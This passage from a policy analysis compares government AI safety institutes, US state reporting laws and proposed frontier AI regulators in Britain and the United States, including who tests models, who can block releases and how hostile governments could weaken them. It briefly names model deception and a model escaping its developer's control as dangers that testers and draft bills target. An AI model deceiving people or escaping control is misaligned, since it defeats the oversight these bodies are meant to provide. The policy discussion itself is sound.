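Japan founded its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the industry ministry. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no penalties. Late that year the government said it would double the institute's staff.

Canada announced its institute in November 2024, with C$50m over five years, and placed it in the industry department. A bill to regulate AI was before Parliament at the time but lapsed two months later, when the prime minister ended the session. The institute has no powers over developers.

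Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety body in May 2024. The country has no general AI law. The centre works with the government's media and technology regulator, which publishes voluntary testing tools. Being hosted by a university may give its researchers more academic freedom, but the centre relies on public money, as the other safety bodies do.

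India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a hub that funds and coordinates work at universities and other partners. It falls under the electronics and IT ministry's programme for expanding Indian AI. The government's November 2025 guidelines gave it an advisory role and relied mainly on existing laws.

### The network between institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The members compare methods and test models together, for example to see whether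 a model behaves as safely in other languages as it does in English. An early exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the members didn't need a developer to grant them access. The network can't secure access itself because it has no authority over developers or governments. During the 17-day interruption in 2026, Britain had to depend on the US government changing its mind.

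### American states receive reports but do not test

California and New York have given existing state agencies legal duties on frontier AI. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation.

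From January 2027, reports in New York will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and here too the attorney general will go to court over violations. Neither state's law gives the office that receives reports a right to test models.

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in January 2027. It goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can check whether a company follows its own safety plan without testing whether the plan is good enough.

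The states therefore receive information but have no one to test models, and the federal institute, CAISI, has testers but no right to information. California's office may pass incident reports to the federal government. CAISI could use them to decide what to test, but neither it nor California could make the developer hand over the model.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Host | Power to compel access | Relation to a regulator | Major changes since |
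|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision, then AI Act | Commission's digital department | Yes, since August 2026 | Is the regulator for general-purpose models | More AI products to supervise from 2026 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Executive, then AI Basic Act | Public research laboratory | None itself; ministry can inspect companies | Supports the ministry | Named in law from January 2026 |
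| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Executive | Industry department | None | Advises existing regulators | General AI law dropped |
| Japan | February 2024 | Executive | Agency under industry ministry | None | Advises ministries | AI law without penalties, 2025 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Executive | Industry department | None | No AI regulator | AI bill lapsed, January 2025 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Executive | University | None | Works with the media and technology regulator | Leading part in joint tests |
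| India | January 2025 | Executive | IT ministry's AI programme | None | Advises ministries | Advisory role set out in 2025 guidelines |
| California | Duties from January 2026 | State law (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | None; receives reports | Attorney general enforces | None major |
| New York | Duties from January 2027 | State law (RAISE Act) | Department of Financial Services | None; will receive reports | Attorney general enforces | Registration opened in 2026 |
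| UK (AISI) | November 2023 | Executive | Business and science department | None | No frontier AI regulator | New name 2025, new department 2026 |
| US (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Executive | Standards agency in Commerce Department | None | No frontier AI regulator | Two new names, White House control, publication halted |

Every testing body in the table began with an executive decision, including the two that now have a law behind them. No government has yet passed a law and then built a frontier testing body from nothing. California and New York came closest, but they gave the work to existing departments that do no testing. The table therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what happens when a government founds the body first, but almost none about what happens when it passes the law first.

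The laws behind these bodies also differ greatly in the powers they grant. The EU's law gives the tester access to a model's weights, with large fines for refusal, while South Korea's mentions the institute but leaves a ministry to enforce the rules with small fines. Classifying bodies by whether they have a statute would group these two together, although a developer would treat them quite differently.

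The bodies barely differ in their independence from ministers. Most belong to departments or agencies that also promote industry or technology. None has the fixed terms and protected budget of a strong independent agency, so comparing them can't show whether those protections would help.

Other differences between the countries make it even harder to isolate the effect of a law. The EU can threaten to shut companies out of a market of about 450 million people, a threat Singapore couldn't match with any law. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and made early agreements with the leading companies, and the United States is home to most of those companies. These advantages could be enough to explain which institutes get access to new models, even if legal form has no effect.

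With nine national or EU-wide testing bodies, a convincing pattern can also arise by chance. Suppose the EU, the only one whose testers can compel access, had the best safety record. Even if compulsory access made no difference and each body was equally likely to come first, the EU would come first one time in nine.

A comparison within the EU would be more useful, because the same developers dealt with the same office before and after August 2026. Researchers could check whether developers now answer faster, provide deeper access or disclose more incidents. They could also compare how much access to the same new model a developer gives AISI by agreement and the AI Office under the Act. If AISI kept getting more access, and earlier, that would be a reason to doubt that legal powers are enough to make developers share more.

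## Inquiries, bills and expert proposals: who should test and who should enforce

Governments have tried only a few possible designs for an AI safety body. In 2026, parliamentary committees, members of Congress, AI companies, campaigners and think tanks proposed others. They disagree most about who should test models and who should be able to stop a release. Anyone setting up such a body would also want to know who appoints its leaders, who pays for it, who can compel access, who may publish, when its powers start and what a hostile successor could undo. Almost everyone who made a proposal would gain something if it were adopted.

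### A separate regulator, with the institute as adviser

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026, it treats AISI as a source of expertise for others to act on. Decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, answerable to Parliament and informed by research. Besides the missing powers over access and release, the committee's ten gaps include:

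- no definition of acceptable harm
- weak controls on models that a company trains or uses internally before release
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no duty to report incidents
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights

The missing definition matters most for a power to stop releases. Parliament could fix a threshold of harm in an act, or let ministers set one and revise it as tests improve. Leaving it to ministers is faster, but a later minister could loosen the threshold.

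The committee doubts that any single measure would be enough and suggests that Britain may need targeted regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could be the most useful in an emergency. A similar general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act let ministers bring genetic engineering under legal control in 1978 without a new act.

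Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls more directly for an AI bill and a new regulator. It heard about a different set of harms, including sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, and cameras that recognise faces in public places. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but no single body coordinates their work, and developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. The committee would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk.

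A regulator built for that work would mostly hire experts in discrimination and data protection. It would need AISI's advice to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the two committees' proposals could be compatible. They could also give one organisation competing priorities, because rights complaints would arrive every day while catastrophic risks would rarely produce any.

Under either plan, ministers would probably appoint the leaders and taxpayers would pay. Compelling access would require an act, so no powers could start until Parliament passed one. A later government hostile to the regulator would need another act to abolish it, but could appoint a leader who never stopped anything. AISI could still embarrass such a regulator if the law let it publish its findings first.

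The business committee has an economic reason to want a stronger AISI, because it hopes Britain can export AI testing and assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that does not sell AI models, has described the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to a peer who quoted it in a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Turning the institute into the regulator

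ControlAI would give AISI the power to license frontier developers and enforce safety standards. The rules would cover models above set thresholds of computing power and general ability. ControlAI calls the new regulator independent but would put it under the science department, which ministers have since abolished. Its independence from ministers would therefore depend on the act's rules on appointments, dismissal and funding.

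The best argument for this design is speed. The testing body in the earlier example prevented only 17.5% of harms, partly because it had a 50% chance of persuading someone to act. If the testers could act on their own findings, the figure would double to 35%, even before the law improved their access.

A regulator that both tests and licenses models has a reason to play down faults its testers find after it has licensed a model. Licensing also needs lawyers, inspectors and an appeals process, and urgent applications could crowd out research. If one body does both jobs, a hostile government could weaken testing and enforcement by replacing one person. If the bodies are separate, it would have to replace two people, and the tester might keep publishing even if the regulator did nothing.

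ControlAI campaigns to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing, deploying or operating such a system, and would create powers to monitor and control related work. Someone who shares that aim will want a licensing body that often refuses licences, but developers would probably tell such a body only what the law required.

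AISI has not asked for regulatory powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in October, says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards. This is weak evidence of what its staff think, because a team inside a ministry can hardly campaign for powers that ministers have not offered.

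### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would make testing by the US institute compulsory without letting the institute block a release. This would improve on voluntary agreements, because a company could not respond to an unfavourable report by withdrawing the institute's access. It would also keep scientists out of decisions about what companies may sell.

The problems are the deadline and the loss of state laws, both of which Khan criticised. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and the institute can test only 15 on time. The other 25 could then legally go on sale untested. The president's officials would run the institute and Congress would fund it, so a government that disliked testing could leave posts empty.

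Congress could reduce the problem by pausing the deadline whenever a developer provides incomplete access. It could also keep the state laws in force until the institute has published working methods for the risks those laws cover. OpenAI would benefit from the proposal as it stands, because one federal test would replace several sets of state rules. However, it has also asked Congress to give the institute more money, which would make missed deadlines rarer.

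### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
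| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary can block a release |

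Representatives Obernolte and Franklin, both Republicans, led the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan, a Democrat, as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill gave developers duties that varied with their size, including independent audits and incident reports. It aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules by setting national ones. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state rules in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

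Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could improve on current practice by setting public criteria.

A licence also means that models must wait when the regulator is short of staff. In the example with 40 models and capacity for 15, 25 would be held back. Their developers would have a strong reason to ask Congress to provide more testers or abolish the licence. If a regulator can block releases but doesn't license them, a staff shortage may attract no attention, because every model it fails to examine goes on sale.

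The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally or released them. The American institute could require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the institute ban fully automated AI research. Like any resident inspectors, evaluators who work inside one company for years may come to share its views, so the government would probably need to rotate them.

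*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. At the growth rate used earlier, the computing power behind the leading models would increase eightfold in that time.

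Because of the delay, most of the powers in an act passed in June 2027 would begin in December 2028, about a month before the next presidential inauguration. The officials who had prepared to use them might leave within weeks. If the act funded hiring and test development from the first day, the next administration would at least inherit a working team.

All three regulators would answer to a Commerce secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. A hostile president could leave the emergency power unused or, under the MONITOR Act, approve everything. Two parts of the SAFE AI Act would be harder for a president to block. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and an injured company could sue regardless of the president's views. States could also keep enforcing their own stronger laws.

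The sponsors have political interests. Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters want. Jacobs and Schiff represent California, and the bills would leave that state's frontier AI law in place. Maloy, the only Republican backing any of the three bills, has emphasised that Utah and other states should have room to set their own safeguards. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

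### An industry body under a public supervisor

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees brokerage firms. It works in two layers:

1. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them.
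2. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most new rules, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved effective. By AISI's estimates, 30 days would usually allow a full round of expert red-teaming, which outside testers now rarely have time for.

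The voluntary stage could start without a law, and Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal along these lines. But somebody has to decide when the process has been shown to work. If the developers on the board took part in that decision, they could keep finding reasons to wait.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think this form could work but worry about who pays. They compare it to credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The public lost trust in that arrangement in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but people still worry that the public members may develop conflicts of interest over time.

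This problem is worse for AI because fewer companies would pay. FINRA has thousands of member firms, although the large ones pay much more than the small ones. If five AI developers split the cost equally, each would supply 20% of the budget and could cause a crisis by withholding its share.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the SEC. FINRA's power to punish firms depends on this federal agency being able to overrule it, and in November 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would probably need a similar public supervisor before it could keep a model off the market, so Congress would still have to create a regulator.

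Nguyen and colleagues propose different funders for different functions. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers could pay for shared testing tools. Research institutes and civil rights groups would run the evaluations. Developers would sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

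They also suggest a sensible approach to publication, in which the public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and details of dangerous abilities would be classified. They want the body to set these tiers before its first classified finding, because officials tend to widen national security restrictions that nobody has defined. A small group with security clearance would use intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

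Google has an interest in rules that it helps to design and can easily afford to follow. Nguyen and colleagues also have an interest in what they propose, since they work at think tanks and would give such organisations a large part in designing and running the system. A hostile president could not abolish a private body by order, but could tell the supervising agency to ignore it or to stop making testing a condition of release.

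### Private verifiers, a clearinghouse or an endowed institute

Private verifiers are companies or nonprofits that check a developer's models or safety claims. They may become common before Congress acts, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill centred on such verifiers. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies and their models periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

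Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The word "imminent" supports this argument. If testers thought there was a 1% chance that a model would help someone kill a million people within the next five years, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably say that nothing was imminent.

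Anthropic has an interest in a narrow rule because the government forced two of its models offline in June 2026. The company also has a fair argument for one, since officials never published the standard they applied in that case. A better rule might state the dangers as precisely as Anthropic's draft does but let officials weigh a small chance of a very large harm.

Verifiers paid by developers have a reason to be lenient even if no fee depends on the result, because they want to be hired again. A developer that can hire several verifiers and show only the best report can also get a faulty model passed more easily, even if every verifier is honest. If each verifier has an 80% chance of catching a serious fault and their mistakes are unrelated, a faulty model passes a single test 20% of the time, but passes at least one of three tests about 49% of the time.

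An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues provides good evidence that better rules can help. They studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. Some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI test is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, but a regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly cheaply.

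A clearinghouse could run such a system without testing anything itself. It would assign the verifiers, collect the fees, maintain common tools and keep every report, including those unfavourable to a developer. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest that research and civil rights organisations jointly coordinate the existing evaluators. The clearinghouse would need little money and few engineers, who are scarce. But it would be an attractive target for spies and lobbyists because it would hold results from every leading developer.

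An endowed institute would be funded by the returns on a large gift or a single public grant, and trustees would appoint its head. To match AISI's current budget of £66m a year, it would need about £1.65bn invested, earning 4% a year above inflation. No minister could cut that income after a critical report, so this design is the best protected against a hostile successor.

An institute funded and run outside government could publish what it liked, but it could not compel access or stop a release, so developers could shut it out. Its trustees can also drift from the founders' purpose. A law could give the institute a right of access while leaving its money and leadership outside government, but a later legislature could remove that right.

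### The designs side by side

Some entries in the table are inferences from how similar bodies work, since several of the proposals are still outlines.

| Design | Who appoints and pays | Who can stop a release | If officials do nothing | Easiest way for a hostile government to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator, AISI advises | Ministers; taxpayers | Regulator or ministers | Release goes ahead | Appoint a regulator who never acts |
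| AISI as licensing regulator | Ministers; taxpayers or licence fees | AISI | Developer must wait | Replace one head |
| Compulsory test without a veto (OpenAI) | President's officials; Congress | Not the tester | Release goes ahead | Leave testing posts empty |
| Commerce regulator with blocking power (FRONTIER, SAFE AI) | President's officials; Congress | Government | Release goes ahead, subject to any standards in force | Never use the power |
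| Commerce licensing (MONITOR) | President's officials; Congress | Regulator | Developer must wait | Approve everything |
| Industry body (Google) | Mixed board; developers | Public supervisor, if a law creates one | Release probably goes ahead after 30 days | Tell the supervisor to ignore it |
| Registered verifiers (Anthropic) | Verifiers' own boards; developers | Government, for a short list of imminent dangers | Release goes ahead | Ignore the verifiers' reports |
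| Endowed institute | Trustees; endowment | Nobody | Release goes ahead | Take away any right of access |

The designs differ more in the fourth column than on the usual question of whether the tester should also be the regulator. Making developers wait delays useful models if the regulator is slow, while letting releases go ahead depends on somebody being willing to object in time. A compromise would make developers wait for a fixed period, which officials could extend once if they published a reason.

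What the public learns will depend on whether the body has a duty to publish, as well as on its design. A legislature could impose this duty under any of the designs, except perhaps a wholly private institute. It would cost little and would help voters and journalists notice when an appointed regulator had stopped acting.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

In the Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a peer who had served in the previous government opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles to AI and to balance those principles against their duties on growth and innovation. He also praised the AI Security Institute.

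Leaving AI to existing sector regulators is reasonable for most uses. A medical regulator understands hospitals, can test a diagnostic tool where doctors will use it, and already has legal powers. A general AI regulator would duplicate that work and might do it worse. Companies would also have to fill in two sets of forms for one product.

Like the government's policy of regulating AI at the point of use, the approach does not cover dangers that fall outside every sector or appear before a model has any users. Its supporters could accept a narrow law for such cases, covering access to frontier models and serious incidents, and leave everything else unchanged.

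### Whether a strong regulator would protect the largest companies

Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will welcome rules that keep out rivals. A House of Lords committee warned in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that developers of open models (which anyone can download) and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. The committee wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to strengthen governance and transparency in the science department and its AI institute.

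One worry about licensing is that its fixed costs weigh more on small developers. If testing and paperwork cost $20m a year, a developer with revenue of $50bn would spend 0.04% of it on them, and one with revenue of $200m would spend 10%. A waiting period also hurts a company with one product more than a company with twenty. Licensing poses the greatest risk to developers of open models, because they cannot withdraw a released model if the regulator changes its mind.

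Tiered duties like those in the original FRONTIER Act would reduce the burden on small companies. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and a threshold based on company size would miss it. Public funding for the tests would be a better solution, because small developers could be held to the same safety standard without paying for the tests themselves. However, it would cost the government more and spare the largest companies an expense they could easily bear.

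The proposals offer mixed evidence that regulation would entrench leading developers. Google's and Anthropic's plans would let developers pay for oversight, which suits rich companies. But Anthropic's narrow blocking rule would also ease the burden on its rivals, and the strictest American bill came from legislators, not a leading developer. The fear of entrenchment is a good reason to examine who bears the costs of a rule, but not to deny AISI a right to see models.

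### International principles before a British law

The British government wants countries to agree on principles for AI before it considers a dedicated domestic bill, though it has not ruled one out. Narayan (2026) told the business committee in September that ministers were examining how existing institutions should respond and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November Burnham described his evidence to the Liaison Committee as the start of a new conversation about AI, according to the transcript Byrne published.

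There are good arguments for this sequence. A foreign developer might respond to a strict British rule by releasing its models elsewhere first, or the rule might conflict with an order from the developer's own government. Both problems would be less likely if several governments had already accepted the same principles, which a later bill could then copy. Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 also gives it an unusual opportunity to seek such agreement.

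Ministers have their own reasons to prefer seeking international agreement, which gives the Prime Minister a prominent role and postpones an argument with companies whose investment Britain wants. The business committee shares the international aim and is taking evidence on a global convention in 2027, but it also wants domestic measures in the short and medium term.

Timing is the main weakness of the government's plan. If countries agreed on principles at the end of 2027 and a bill then took the 30 months used in the earlier example, its powers would take effect in mid-2030. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. A bill that Parliament has not passed by then will lapse, and the next government might not want to revive it.

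The Tony Blair Institute said the government should give a clear timetable for any later bill. A timetable would let Parliament and the public see when the search for agreement had gone on too long. The institute is not an obvious advocate of quick legislation, because it has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing power to AI developers.

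Britain could also pass a short act while the talks continued. It would not need other countries' consent to give AISI a right to see models that developers offer in Britain, or to create a duty to report serious incidents and a duty to publish. These measures would not cover a model that a company withheld from Britain, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But they are unlikely to contradict any principles the G20 might adopt, and they would give British negotiators a working example to show the other countries.
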